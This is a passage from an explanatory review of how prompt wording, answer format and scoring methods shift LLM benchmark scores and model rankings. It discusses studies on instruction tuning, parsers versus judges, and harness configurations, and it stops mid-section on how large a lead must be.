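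In their second test, they copied the activations for one prompt into a run with an equivalent prompt and let the remaining layers continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the probabilities of the right answer under the two prompts typically differed by a factor of 12 without copying. Copying a quarter of the way through the network reduced the factor to 5, and copying three quarters of the way through reduced it to 2. All eleven models showed the same pattern. This is evidence that, within a model, the distance between two prompts' activations helps cause the difference in probabilities, though the result is unsurprising because later layers work from the activations they receive. Why some models spread equivalent prompts further apart than others is still a matter of conjecture.

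The type of change also matters. In most cases, typos moved the activations furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. Liu and Chu attribute this to the way typos break words into unfamiliar tokens. That could explain why typos hurt all the open-weight models about equally in *Brittlebench* while a persona did not. Typos give every model a damaged question, whereas the effect of a persona, which leaves the question intact, depends on what the model has learned to do with such text. This explanation is a conjecture, but it makes post-training a natural place to look for differences between models.

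### Instruction tuning makes long answers easier to disrupt

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, asked models 40 questions that call for a detailed explanation, such as how vaccines work. They then added a small restriction to the end of the user's message, such as a ban on commas or the word "the". Another language model, GPT-4o, read the restricted and unrestricted replies side by side and rated how comprehensive each was on a scale of 1 to 10.

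They tested three models both before and after post-training. The table gives the average ratings over eight restrictions.

| | Unrestricted | Restricted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 5.82 | 6.23 | +7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 8.97 | 4.66 | −48.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 6.36 | 5.88 | −7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 8.89 | 6.59 | −25.9% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 6.01 | 5.33 | −11.2% |
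| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 8.28 | 6.84 | −17.4% |

The two versions of a model share their architecture and pre-training, so the difference between them must come from post-training or something that goes with it, such as the chat template. Comparing them therefore gives stronger evidence than comparing model families. It is still not a controlled intervention, because developers change many things during post-training and the comparison cannot show which of them matters.

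The instruction-tuned models also differ from one another. Qwen2.5-7B lost nearly three times as much as Mistral 7B, the opposite of what one would expect from their penetration depths. OLMo 3 7B lost 37.7%, and Llama 3.3 70B lost 34.7%, more than its 8-billion-parameter relative. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues attribute such differences to the training recipe, which is plausible but untested.

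These percentages measure the quality of a reply, not its accuracy. In a blinded test, ten human raters found that correctness fell less than comprehensiveness. Qwen lost 21.8% in correctness and 46.9% in comprehensiveness, while Mistral lost 6.0% and 17.4%. Most of the damage came from omission. In a sample of 192 pairs, the restricted replies kept only half of the factual claims in the unrestricted ones.

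Base models may lose less comprehensiveness partly because they have less to lose, as their unrestricted replies scored only about 6. For Llama and Mistral, even the restricted replies of the instruction-tuned version scored higher on average than the unrestricted replies of the base version. A base model might also ignore the restriction, which would leave its replies unchanged.

At least two of the restrictions do not force a reply to be so short. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues let each model answer freely and then rewrite its answer without commas or without "the", the length recovered:

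| | Restricted from the start | Free answer, then rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 59% |

(Each figure is a share of the length of the unrestricted answer.)

This intervention indicates that, under these two bans, most of the lost length comes from how the model approaches the task, not from an inability to write at length while obeying the ban. However, the rewriting prompt also told the model to stay comprehensive, so a fair comparison would include the same reminder in the single-step version. Under the comma ban, Qwen recovered only 40% of its length, so the ban itself may be an obstacle for that model.

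Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conjecture that instruction tuning teaches a narrow set of templates for good answers. If a restriction blocks a token used in those templates, the model gives a short reply instead. In their most striking example, an instruction to omit the conversational opening ("Certainly!") cut Qwen's replies from 448 words to 113. But a model could also take such an instruction as a request for brevity, since people who ask for no pleasantries often want a short answer.

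They also found that a simple statistical model could predict the length of a reply from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the language model had written anything. It explained between 51% and 94% of the variation in length, and more in the worst-affected models, which is almost inevitable. In Qwen, a restriction shortens replies by more than 80%, so detecting the restriction is enough to predict most of the variation. The finding shows that the activations contain this information, but it doesn't explain why Qwen reacts so strongly.

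### Instruction tuning makes models steadier under changes of layout

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, found apparently the opposite. They tested 50 open-weight models on multiple-choice questions, using five versions of the prompt that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. Almost all instruction-tuned models were less sensitive to these changes than their base versions.

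Their measure looks beneath the answer, at how the words of a question combine to produce it. They mask words in every possible combination and record the log odds of the right answer each time. The interaction effect of a group of words is what the whole group contributes beyond its smaller parts. For two words, *a* and *b*, it is

*I* = *v*(*a*, *b*) − *v*(*a*) − *v*(*b*) + *v*(neither)

where *v* is the log odds with only those words visible. Qin and colleagues use the idiom "green hand", which means a beginner. In invented numbers, if the log odds are 0 with neither word, 0.1 with "green", 0.2 with "hand" and 1.5 with both, the interaction effect is 1.2. Most of the meaning comes from the combination.

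A model's sensitivity measures how much its larger effects change between two versions of the prompt. For each effect, the difference between the two versions is divided by the average size of the two effects, which gives 0 if the effect stays the same, 0.67 if it doubles and 2 if it changes sign. These values are averaged over effects, questions and pairs of prompts. Sensitivity ranged from 1.27 for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-72B to 1.75 for the base version of Mistral 7B. Both are high, since even 1.27 is what one would get if every effect changed more than fourfold.

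Much of this instability does not change the model's answer. In the cases that Qin and colleagues examined closely, 60% to 80% of the larger effects were unstable even when the model gave the same answer. Models with higher instability scores did give less consistent answers, but a lower score does not guarantee a smaller change in accuracy.

They credit supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example replies. They suggest that it teaches a model what a prompt's layout is for, so the model can focus on the question. The comparison offers the same kind of evidence as the tests with banned words, and it supports the idea that post-training as a whole plays a role. It does not isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning, because many instruction-tuned models have also gone through reinforcement learning.

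### How both results can hold

The two studies changed different things. Switching "Answer" to "ANSWER" is a formatting change, and post-training teaches a model to ignore such details. A ban on commas is an instruction, and post-training rewards following instructions. The same training could therefore make a model less sensitive to the first change and more sensitive to the second. A base model hasn't had this training, so it may do worse with unfamiliar formatting and largely ignore the ban.

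The studies also measured different outcomes. A multiple-choice answer takes one token and needs no plan, while a long explanation depends on an early decision about length and structure. A small change at the start can grow as the model writes, and the same may happen in long reasoning. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found one exception that fits this explanation, which is that the restrictions did not harm Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics questions, where it writes short, formulaic answers. Qwen2.5-7B still lost 51% on those questions, so short answers cannot fully explain the difference.

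A persona in a system prompt lies between these cases. Like a change of capitals, it is irrelevant to the right answer, but it reads as something to act on. Models trained differently could therefore treat it differently. This is the most plausible explanation for the persona results in *Brittlebench* and in the tests by Hu and colleagues, though it remains a conjecture. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from answers in a format that the scoring software could not read.

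This account also doesn't predict the results for every pair of models. *Brittlebench* found that the persona had little effect on Qwen3-8B, but that quotation marks, which give no instruction, greatly reduced its accuracy. Chatterjee and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowered sensitivity to the prompt template in Llama 2 7B and raised it in Mistral 7B, so post-training evidently doesn't have a uniform effect on sensitivity to layout. A direct test would be to train copies of one base model on different data, for instance with and without varied preambles, and compare how much their accuracy shifts.

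Architecture may also affect how sensitive a model is to prompt changes. Qin and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, were more sensitive than dense models from the same family, which use all of them. The difference persisted when they compared models that use a similar number of parameters per token. They suggest that a change in the prompt can send the question's tokens through different parts of the network, but they did not test this explanation. The models they compared also differ in training, so architecture may not be the cause of the difference.

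## Does the model lose ability, or does the scoring miss its answer?

Both happen. A crude scoring method can produce swings of tens of points while the model's written answers hardly change. In one small test, a new prompt raised the same model's score from 0% to 73%, largely by changing the form of its replies. But when people graded one model's replies to 12 versions of each question, the verdict differed between versions for about a quarter of the questions, so some answers do change. Much of this evidence comes from changes to the user's message, though a test of Phi-3.5-mini and a study of generated code varied the system prompt.

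### Four ways to lose a point

A parser is the part of a harness that picks the final answer out of a reply, often by searching for a fixed pattern of text. Suppose a question asks which of four planets is the largest, the right option is B (Jupiter), and the parser looks for "Answer:" followed by a letter. A preamble could make the model lose this point in four ways, shown here with invented replies.

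| Failure | Reply |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer | "Answer: D" |
| Right answer in a form the parser rejects | "It's Jupiter, the second option." |
| Refusal or off-task reply | "As a statesman, I believe every planet deserves our respect." |
| Reply cut off by the length limit | "Let's compare the diameters. Mars is about 6,800 km across, and" |

Most harnesses score all four replies as zero, but only "Answer: D" shows that the model chose the wrong option. The reply that names Jupiter is correct, and the statesman's reply and the unfinished one don't show whether the model knew the answer.

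Such failures are common. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Several tests used a 25-token limit from an older benchmark suite, and this limit was too short for models that explain themselves before answering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and the scoring counted every refusal as wrong. In another test, the prompt required a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two, such as "west north", so a model that followed the prompt could not get them right. 47 models scored zero on those 52 questions.

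Models of similar size differ greatly in how often a parser fails on their replies. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a parser based on text patterns failed on 1.3% of replies from Falcon 3 7B and 11.8% from EuroLLM 9B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The gap was wider between two 3B models, at 2.5% for Falcon 3 and 47.4% for a Llama 3 model. A preamble that makes replies a little less tidy could therefore lower one model's score far more than another's, even if both still answer correctly.

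### Replacing rigid scoring with a judge

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the evaluation rather than the models. They tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Each benchmark had 12 prompt templates for the user's message. On multiple-choice questions, these varied the instruction, the option labels and the requested answer format. For example, one template asked for the answer in the form "I have chosen option [choice]", while another ended with "Response:". The models always chose the most probable next token.

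Hua and colleagues compared conventional scoring with a judge, a language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the reply and decides whether the two answers match. The judge was usually Gemini 2.0 Flash. The conventional method depended on the benchmark:

- On ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA (another science test) and GPQA Diamond, the software compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options.
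- On MATH, it extracted the marked final answer and checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the reference.
- On NarrativeQA, which asks about books and film scripts, it counted shared words. If the reference was "50 years", the reply "Fifty years" earned half marks.
- SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, had no conventional method, so only the judge scored it.

The largest change was for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge. Under conventional scoring its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge it averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues also give the judged range as 17 points, but 12 scores that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so this is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

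Rankings became more stable too. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates.

| | Conventional scoring | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | – |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | – | – | 0.81 |

The first two columns give the fair comparison, because conventional scoring on the multiple-choice tests covered only the four open-weight models. On ARC-Challenge, the commercial models all score well above these four and rarely change places with them, so including the commercial models raises the correlation. With four models, swapping two models with adjacent ranks lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so the 0.50 for GPQA Diamond means templates still reordered the models considerably, even with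 a judge.

In the multiple-choice results, conventional scoring compared option probabilities, while the judge read written replies, so both the way the model answered and the way it was graded changed. Conventional scoring used no parser, so these results do not show that a parser missed right answers. Gemma's lowest score, 25%, is what guessing would give, which suggests that under some templates the probabilities carried almost no information about the model's choice.

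MATH is a cleaner test because the parser and the judge both graded written answers, and their results were similarly stable. Hua and colleagues conclude that a well-designed parser can be as stable as a judge. The evidence therefore best supports their thesis as a claim about crude scoring methods. The thesis also holds for an older model, Llama 2 7B. Using a judge reduced the standard deviation of its accuracy across paraphrased prompts from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised its mean accuracy from 37% to 56%.

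### Some answers do change

Hua and colleagues also had three students grade replies by hand. For each benchmark, the students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The 12 answers to a question were either all right or all wrong for 88% of questions in SimpleQA, 86% in ARC-Challenge, 80% in OpenbookQA, 68% in MATH, 66% in NarrativeQA and 52% in GPQA Diamond.

Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. But the average is 73%, so at least one template caused a flip on about 27% of the questions. Rigid matching cannot explain these flips, because people graded the answers. However, 12 templates give many chances for a flip, and any two templates disagree much less often.

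The judge's steady scores on ARC-Challenge are consistent with dozens of flips that mostly cancel out. If Gemma 2 got about 90% of the sample right, as it did on the full benchmark, the published agreement statistic implies that two templates disagree on about 4% of questions, which would be about 49 flips on the full set of 1,172. If each flip were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the two scores would typically differ by seven questions, or 0.6 percentage points. The standard deviation that Hua and colleagues report implies almost the same difference.

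### Judges make errors, and executed code still shifts

The judge can also create variation in the scores. On ARC-Challenge, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.5 points across templates when GPT-4o mini was the judge and 2.0 points when Gemini judged its own replies. The two judges gave nearly the same figures for the other six models. The judge and the students agreed almost perfectly on the multiple-choice tests, but less well on NarrativeQA, where Cohen's kappa was 0.67 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The students agreed with one another only slightly better on NarrativeQA, so some of those answers were probably ambiguous.

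Some harnesses use a language model only to extract the answer, which is easier than grading it. *LogicSkills* (2026) checked 100 such extractions and found one clear error and one ambiguous case. This is reassuring, but a sample of 100 cannot rule out an error rate of 5%. Judges may also be sensitive to the wording of their own prompts, and Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) built the *JudgeSense* benchmark to measure this.

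Code can be scored without a judge, because the harness can run it. Scores still shift, as they did for Python functions in the hidden-date experiment. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) compared five system prompts for code generation and found that the choice significantly affected how often the code passed its tests. On one Java problem, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model passed with only one of the five, a prompt that emphasised reasoning. Each of the others led to a different fault. With the basic prompt, for example, the code treated a byte array as another type of object and would not compile.

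This problem is not typical, because the study chose it for being as sensitive as possible to the prompt. But the phrasing of the replies can't explain these failures. The test suite checks only whether the code works, and these four programs would have failed for any user who ran them.

### Two collapses caused by form

Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026), in *Augur*, describe a system that predicts how people will react to a change in a product or policy, then makes one of five recommendations: ship, revise, delay, segment (use different rules for different groups) or mitigate. They gave three models the same 11 cases with two prompts, the one used in the finished system and a generic request for a verdict. Qwen3-32B, which they had fine-tuned for the system, got 8 of the 11 right (73%) with the first prompt and none with the generic one.

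With the generic prompt, the models replied with actions such as "delay_release", "proceed_with_mitigations" and "rollback", but the scorer accepted only the five exact names. Of the three models, the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B did best with the usual prompt and worst with the generic one. Khedar and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning, which had tied the model's output format closely to the usual prompt.

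Eleven cases are too few to measure the size of the effect (the 95% interval for 8 out of 11 is about 43% to 90%), but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance (exact paired test, p = 0.008). Khedar and colleagues attribute the entire difference to the form of the replies. That is plausible for "delay_release", which clearly means "delay", but translating all the replies into the five names would show how many of the verdicts were right.

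Another experiment in the same study shows that a prompt can also change the verdicts themselves. When Khedar and colleagues added definitions of the five actions, accuracy on 50 cases rose from 46% to 80% for Claude Sonnet 5, from 44% to 68% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 38% to 66% for GPT-5.2. Their results list no unparseable replies for these models with either prompt. Without the definitions, the models had chosen "mitigate" far too often. Sonnet chose it in 36 of the 50 cases, although it was the correct answer in only 10. The definitions gave the models relevant information, so this gain is not a sign of fragility.

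Desai and colleagues tested whether Phi-3.5-mini could identify toxic online comments, with and without a system prompt telling it to respond only with "True" or "False". Without this instruction or any worked examples, nearly all of its replies were unparseable. With the instruction, nearly all were parseable, and accuracy was stable across prompts with zero, two and four examples.

Desai and colleagues normally allowed only 5 to 10 tokens for short answers, which may have cut off some of the unparseable replies. Either way, a tester who removed this system prompt would see accuracy fall sharply without learning whether the model had become worse at recognising toxic comments.

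Worked examples were a less effective substitute for the instruction. They made more replies parseable, but they also moved the model's answers towards the examples' even split between "True" and "False", whereas 89% of the benchmark's correct answers are "False". Changing a prompt to fix the format can therefore also change the answers.

### What accuracy among parseable replies reveals

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with and without a preamble, with these invented results:

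| | Without the preamble | With the preamble |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 550 |
| Wrong | 290 | 290 |
| Unparseable | 10 | 160 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 55% |
| Accuracy among parseable replies | 70.7% | 65.5% |

Accuracy falls by 15 points and the share of unparseable replies rises by 15 points, so it is tempting to blame the scoring for the whole loss. Khedar and colleagues use an identity that helps to check this:

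accuracy = share of parseable replies × accuracy among parseable replies

With the preamble, 84% of replies are parseable and 65.5% of those are correct, which gives a score of 55%. If accuracy among parseable replies had stayed at 70.7%, the score would have been 59.4%. By this calculation, the drop in parseable replies accounts for 10.6 points of the loss, and lower accuracy among those replies accounts for the other 4.4.

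But this split assumes that the questions with unparseable answers are as difficult as the rest. The next table shows what happens if they are not, by comparing the model's results on the 840 questions whose answers can still be parsed when the preamble is added.

| Of the 160 unparseable questions, right without the preamble | Accuracy on the other 840, without | Accuracy on the other 840, with | Change |
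|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (mostly easy) | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |
| 112 (typical) | 70.0% | 65.5% | −4.5 points |
| 64 (mostly hard) | 75.7% | 65.5% | −10.2 points |

All three rows are consistent with the same totals. If the lost questions were easy, the model's other answers got no worse overall. If they were hard, accuracy among parseable replies shows only about half of the decline (5.2 of 10.2 points), because the preamble has removed questions the model would often have got wrong anyway.

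Hard questions probably produce unparseable replies more often. *BERT-as-a-Judge* reports a higher failure rate on graduate-level science than on school science for nearly every model. For Gemma 3 12B, the rates are 4.9% on GPQA and 0% on ARC. A tester with the result for each question can avoid the problem by comparing the same 840 questions under both prompts, but the other 160 remain unexplained. The share of right answers with the preamble could be anywhere from 55% to 71%, depending on what the replies to those 160 contain.

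Reading the unparseable replies would settle whether the model failed to answer or the parser missed its answer. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) examined ten such replies from each of 16 models and found a valid answer in only 2 of the 160. The others contained irrelevant explanations, repeated options or no answer. These were the failures left after the researchers had improved their parser, which could already recover answers outside the required format. The share of missed answers therefore depends heavily on the parser, since a crude one also misses correct answers that a better one recovers.

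Studies also differ in how they count these replies. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) records them separately from wrong answers but counts both as incorrect. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes them, which makes almost no difference because they are only 71 of 102,048 replies. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) also excludes them, on the grounds that contradictory answers, extreme length and endless repetition are faults of the model and not of the parser, but that is a better reason to count them as wrong.

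Accuracy among parseable replies can still help check whether a score fell only because of the form of the replies. When Khedar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, its accuracy fell from 46% to 6%, and 35 of its 50 replies could not be parsed. They call this a failure of compliance rather than judgment. But only 3 of the 15 parseable replies were correct, the 20% expected from guessing among five actions. Fifteen replies are too few to be sure, but the model may well have lost ability too.

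### When software reads the reply

A person who reads "It's Jupiter, the second option" has the answer, so only the other three failures matter to that person. Software that expects a letter can't use that reply, so all four failures matter to a developer who builds such software. The relevant score for that developer is accuracy with unparseable replies counted as wrong, but only if the benchmark requires roughly the same format as the software. For example, a model that doesn't box its mathematical answers may still fill in a form correctly.

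However, if two preambles each lower the score by 15 points, the one that produces unparseable replies is usually less dangerous than the one that produces wrong answers. Software can detect a reply it cannot parse and then try again or pass the case to a person, while a wrong answer in the right format goes unnoticed.

A lenient parser can remove this advantage. For school maths problems, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) looks for several answer formats in turn and, if it finds none, takes the last number in the reply. This leaves fewer than 0.1% of replies unparseable. But if the length limit cuts a reply off mid-calculation, the last number may be an intermediate result, which the software then scores as a wrong answer instead of reporting that it found no answer.

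## What do these shifts imply for reported scores and rankings?

Readers can use a benchmark score to judge how well a model does, whether it does better than another model, and whether it will do well in a product with its own system prompt. A harmless rewording of the system prompt has little effect on the first two judgments. It typically moves a multiple-choice score by about half a point, which can reverse a 1-point lead but rarely a 3-point one. Answer format and scoring method matter far more, because they can move a score by tens of points and change which model comes first. The third judgment is the least well supported, because a deployed system prompt contains real instructions, and a score obtained without them is weak evidence of how the model will respond to them.

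The two largest studies in this section changed the question's layout, the task template or the scoring, but not the system prompt, so they are evidence about the harness as a whole.

### One model, 26 scores

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) measured how far the harness alone can move a score. Twelve open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered the same 3,679 four-option questions from ARC, MMLU, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag (a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). Each model answered every question under 26 harness configurations.

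In 24 of these configurations, the model writes its answer. They combine six orders of the options with four prompt templates. Three templates label the options with plain letters, letters in parentheses, or digits, and the fourth uses letters and adds an instruction to read carefully. The other two configurations use likelihood scoring. The model is given the question without the options, and the software picks the option whose words the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. The reference configuration, which stands in for an ordinary leaderboard, uses plain letters and the original order.

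A question is robust for a model if the result is the same under all 26 configurations, whether right or wrong. It is config-fragile if the result changes at least once. Parupudi's accuracy band runs from the share of questions a model gets right under every configuration to the share it gets right under at least one. For Gemma 4 31B, the band runs from 4% to 98%. The range of scores under single configurations is narrower and easier to interpret. Here it is for five of the models, in per cent:

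| | Reference | Lowest | Highest | Configurations in which it ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.0 | 30.6 | 88.6 | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.2 | 52.0 | 83.2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.9 | 55.9 | 80.4 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1 | 45.8 | 64.5 | 0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 62.9 | 47.6 | 66.1 | 1 |

The best model on the reference leaderboard has the widest range, 58 points. Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which rank eleventh and tenth, have the narrowest, at 18.5 and 18.6 points. Ranges also differ by model family. All four Gemma models have ranges above 40 points, but only one of the other eight models does.

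The bottom of Gemma's band is as low as 4% partly because it counts only questions the model answered correctly under all 26 configurations. Suppose a model had a 95% chance of answering any question correctly under each configuration, independently of the others. It would score about 95% under each one but answer only about 26% of the questions correctly under all 26. The same effect inflates Parupudi's finding that, on average, 85% of the answers a model got right under the reference configuration were wrong under at least one other.

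The single-configuration scores avoid this problem, but the lowest ones depend on likelihood scoring. Parupudi reports that likelihood scoring produced the study's lowest score, 28.4% for Gemma 4 12B. It probably also explains Gemma 4 31B's 30.6%, because that model falls to ninth and tenth place in the two configurations that use it. Hiding the options also changes the task, so these configurations differ from the reference in more than how the software reads the answer.

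Gemma 4 31B's scores would still vary widely without likelihood scoring. With digit labels and one of the option orders, it ranked below a runner-up that scored 52.5%, so its own score was at most 52.5%. Its scores over the 24 configurations with written answers therefore span at least 36 points.

Much of that drop may come from the format of the replies. Only the plain-letter template tells the model to reply with just the letter. Parupudi stopped every reply after 8 tokens and counted any reply without a readable answer as wrong, so a model that began with an explanation could lose the point before giving its choice. The parser also capitalized each reply before looking for a stand-alone A, B, C or D, so it would read the article "a" as option A. Parupudi recorded how often the parser found no answer but left separating wrong answers from unreadable ones to future work.

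For ten of the twelve models, the reference score is within 1.5 points of the model's best, so almost all of the range in their scores lies below the reference score. Gemma could not have answered 88% of 3,679 four-option questions correctly by luck, so its low scores show that some configurations elicit its knowledge poorly. A low score under a single unfamiliar format is therefore poor evidence of low ability.

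Changing the wording of a system prompt typically moved Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU accuracy by about half a point, so these ranges would be far too wide as error bars for that effect.

### Letters or digits decide the winner

Four of the twelve models rank first under at least one configuration. Two of them lead only narrowly, Llama 3.3 70B by one question and Mixtral 8x7B by three, both under likelihood scoring. Mixtral no longer ranks first if TruthfulQA is left out. The other two have much larger leads, with a median of 181.5 questions for Gemma 4 31B across the 16 configurations where it ranks first and 98.5 for Qwen3-14B across its eight.

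Whether Gemma or Qwen scores higher depends mainly on the labels. Gemma wins all 12 configurations with plain or parenthesised letters, and Qwen wins all six with digits. The order of the options matters much less. With plain letters, Gemma's score stays between 87.3% and 88.6% across all six orders. Order changes the winner only with the "read carefully" template, where the two models are nearly tied.

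The most striking change is Mixtral's rise from eleventh place to a virtual tie for first, with a margin of only a question or two. Across the whole table, the average configuration reverses the order of about 29% of the 66 pairs of models. This is consistent with *Brittlebench*, in which a single prompt change altered a benchmark's ranking in 63% of cases.

### Does a lead that rests on fragile questions count?

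Parupudi goes further and argues that the order of neighbouring models is "not in the data". Parupudi splits each model's lead over the next-ranked model into two parts, one from questions that are robust for both models and one from all the others. In the ten of 11 neighbouring pairs where one model leads, config-fragile questions account for an average of 95.7% of the lead. On the questions that are robust for both models, five pairs had identical results, four differed on a single question, and two had disagreements that cancelled out.

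The 95.7% is close to what we would expect if a lead were spread evenly over the whole benchmark. Neighbouring models share between 72 and 336 robust questions, about 4% of the total on average, so fragile questions would account for about 96% of such a lead.

A tie on so few questions is also weak evidence. Gemma 4 31B leads Llama 3.3 70B by 4.8 points overall. The same lead on the 75 robust questions they share would put Gemma ahead by 3.6 questions on average, but it is ahead by only one. If the 4.8-point lead did hold on these questions, a difference that small would still occur by chance about one time in eight.

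Small samples cannot explain the result for all pairs together, though. With an even spread, the stronger models would have a combined lead of about 53 robust questions, but they have only four. Robust questions do separate these models less than fragile ones, but the definition of "robust" largely guarantees this. A robust question adds to a lead only if one model answers it correctly under all 26 configurations and the other answers it incorrectly under all 26. A model that can't answer a question will often guess, and 26 random guesses among four options are all wrong less than 0.1% of the time. Nearly every question that a model guesses at therefore counts as fragile.

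In an invented example with 1,000 questions, Model A always answers 800 correctly, Model B always answers 700 of those correctly, and both guess at the rest with a 25% chance of being right. Model A will average 85% and Model B 77.5% under every configuration. Both get all 700 of their shared robust questions right, so Model A's entire 7.5-point lead comes from fragile questions, even though it reflects a real difference in knowledge.

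Parupudi considers the objection that fragile questions might just be the hard ones, and replies that a question every configuration gets wrong counts as robust. This reply accounts for questions a model consistently gets wrong, but not for questions where it guesses.

The number of configurations that reverse a pair is a better test of whether its order is real:

| Higher model | Lower model | Lead (points) | Share from fragile questions | Configurations that reverse the order |
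|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3-14B | 0.1 | 66.7% | 21 of 26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mixtral 8x7B | 1.3 | 100% | 19 of 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Llama 3.3 70B | 4.8 | 99.4% | 8 of 26 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-4B | 5.2 | 100% | 1 of 26 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.2 | 100% | 0 of 26 |

Mixtral's lead over Llama 3.2 3B comes entirely from fragile questions, yet Llama never overtakes Mixtral. The smallest lead between models has the lowest share from fragile questions, yet it reverses most often. This share is therefore almost useless for predicting whether a ranking will hold when the harness changes.

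The eight reversals between Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.3 70B also depend on the answer format. Gemma ranks first or second in all 18 configurations with letters, so the reversals must be the six with digits and the two with likelihood scoring. A reader who knows the format could therefore predict which of the two is ahead, which would not be possible if the ranking changed at random.

Short benchmarks make rankings less stable. Developers often shorten a benchmark by keeping the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones. Parupudi found that the 100 most discriminating questions are fragile for 96% of models on average, compared with 85% for all questions. With those 100 questions, an average of 5.7 models rank first under at least one configuration, compared with four on the full set. The average is 5.1 with 100 random questions, so most of the increase comes from having fewer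 questions.

### Code benchmarks give steadier rankings

*Re-Evaluating Code LLM Benchmarks Under Semantic Mutation* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is an independent check that tested ten open models with 6.7 to 34 billion parameters on eight programming tasks. Each task had 100 templates, the original and 99 variants in which GPT-4o reworded sentences, renamed headings, or changed capitals and separators. The scoring stayed the same.

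They measured how well the templates agree on a ranking with Kendall's W. Let *Rᵢ* be the sum of model *i*'s ranks over *m* templates, and *R̄* the average of these sums over *n* models. Then

W = 12 × Σ (*Rᵢ* − *R̄*)² / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

W is 1 if every template gives the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. With 100 templates, W almost equals the average rank correlation between pairs of templates.

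On seven of the eight tasks, W was between 0.83 and 0.94, so the models ranked in largely the same order across templates. W was only 0.30 on defect detection, which tests whether a model can tell if a Java function contains a bug. In the examples Pan and colleagues print for this task, accuracy lies between 42% and 58%, about what guessing would give on a yes-or-no question. If the models are mostly guessing, they have no real order that could hold across templates.

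Rankings often agreed less across templates when the models came from the same family. When the models wrote tests from a description of a bug, W was 0.94 for all ten models but 0.49 for the three sizes of CodeLlama and 0.06 for Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. For two models, W equals (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of templates that put the first one ahead, so a value of 0.06 means that one of the two Llama models leads with about 62 templates and the other with about 38. Changing the template can reorder models with similar scores but rarely reorders those with scores far apart. Parupudi's neighbouring pairs show the same pattern.

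The original templates in Pan and colleagues' study had fairly typical scores for the set of 100. Their scores lay more than one standard deviation from the set's average in 24% of cases, and Pan and colleagues call these variations substantial and present them as a sign of instability. But a template picked at random would differ by that much about 32% of the time if scores were normally distributed, so this result is not convincing evidence of instability.

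A template that is among the ten best for one model is hardly more likely than any other to be among the ten best for another. The overlap between two models' top-ten lists, measured as the number of templates on both lists divided by the number on at least one, averaged between 0.05 and 0.12 across pairs of models, depending on the task. Two random lists of ten would give about 0.05. Model and prompt interact here too, as they did with the dates that helped some models and not others.

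### How large a lead should be

The earlier measurements of system prompts allow a rough estimate of how large a lead has to be. Suppose that harmless rewordings give each model's score a standard deviation of half a point, as they did for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, and that the two models' shifts are independent. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of 0.7 points under one wording, and the change in that difference from one wording to another has a standard deviation of 1 point. If the shifts are normally distributed, these are the chances that a reported lead reverses when the tester switches to another wording:

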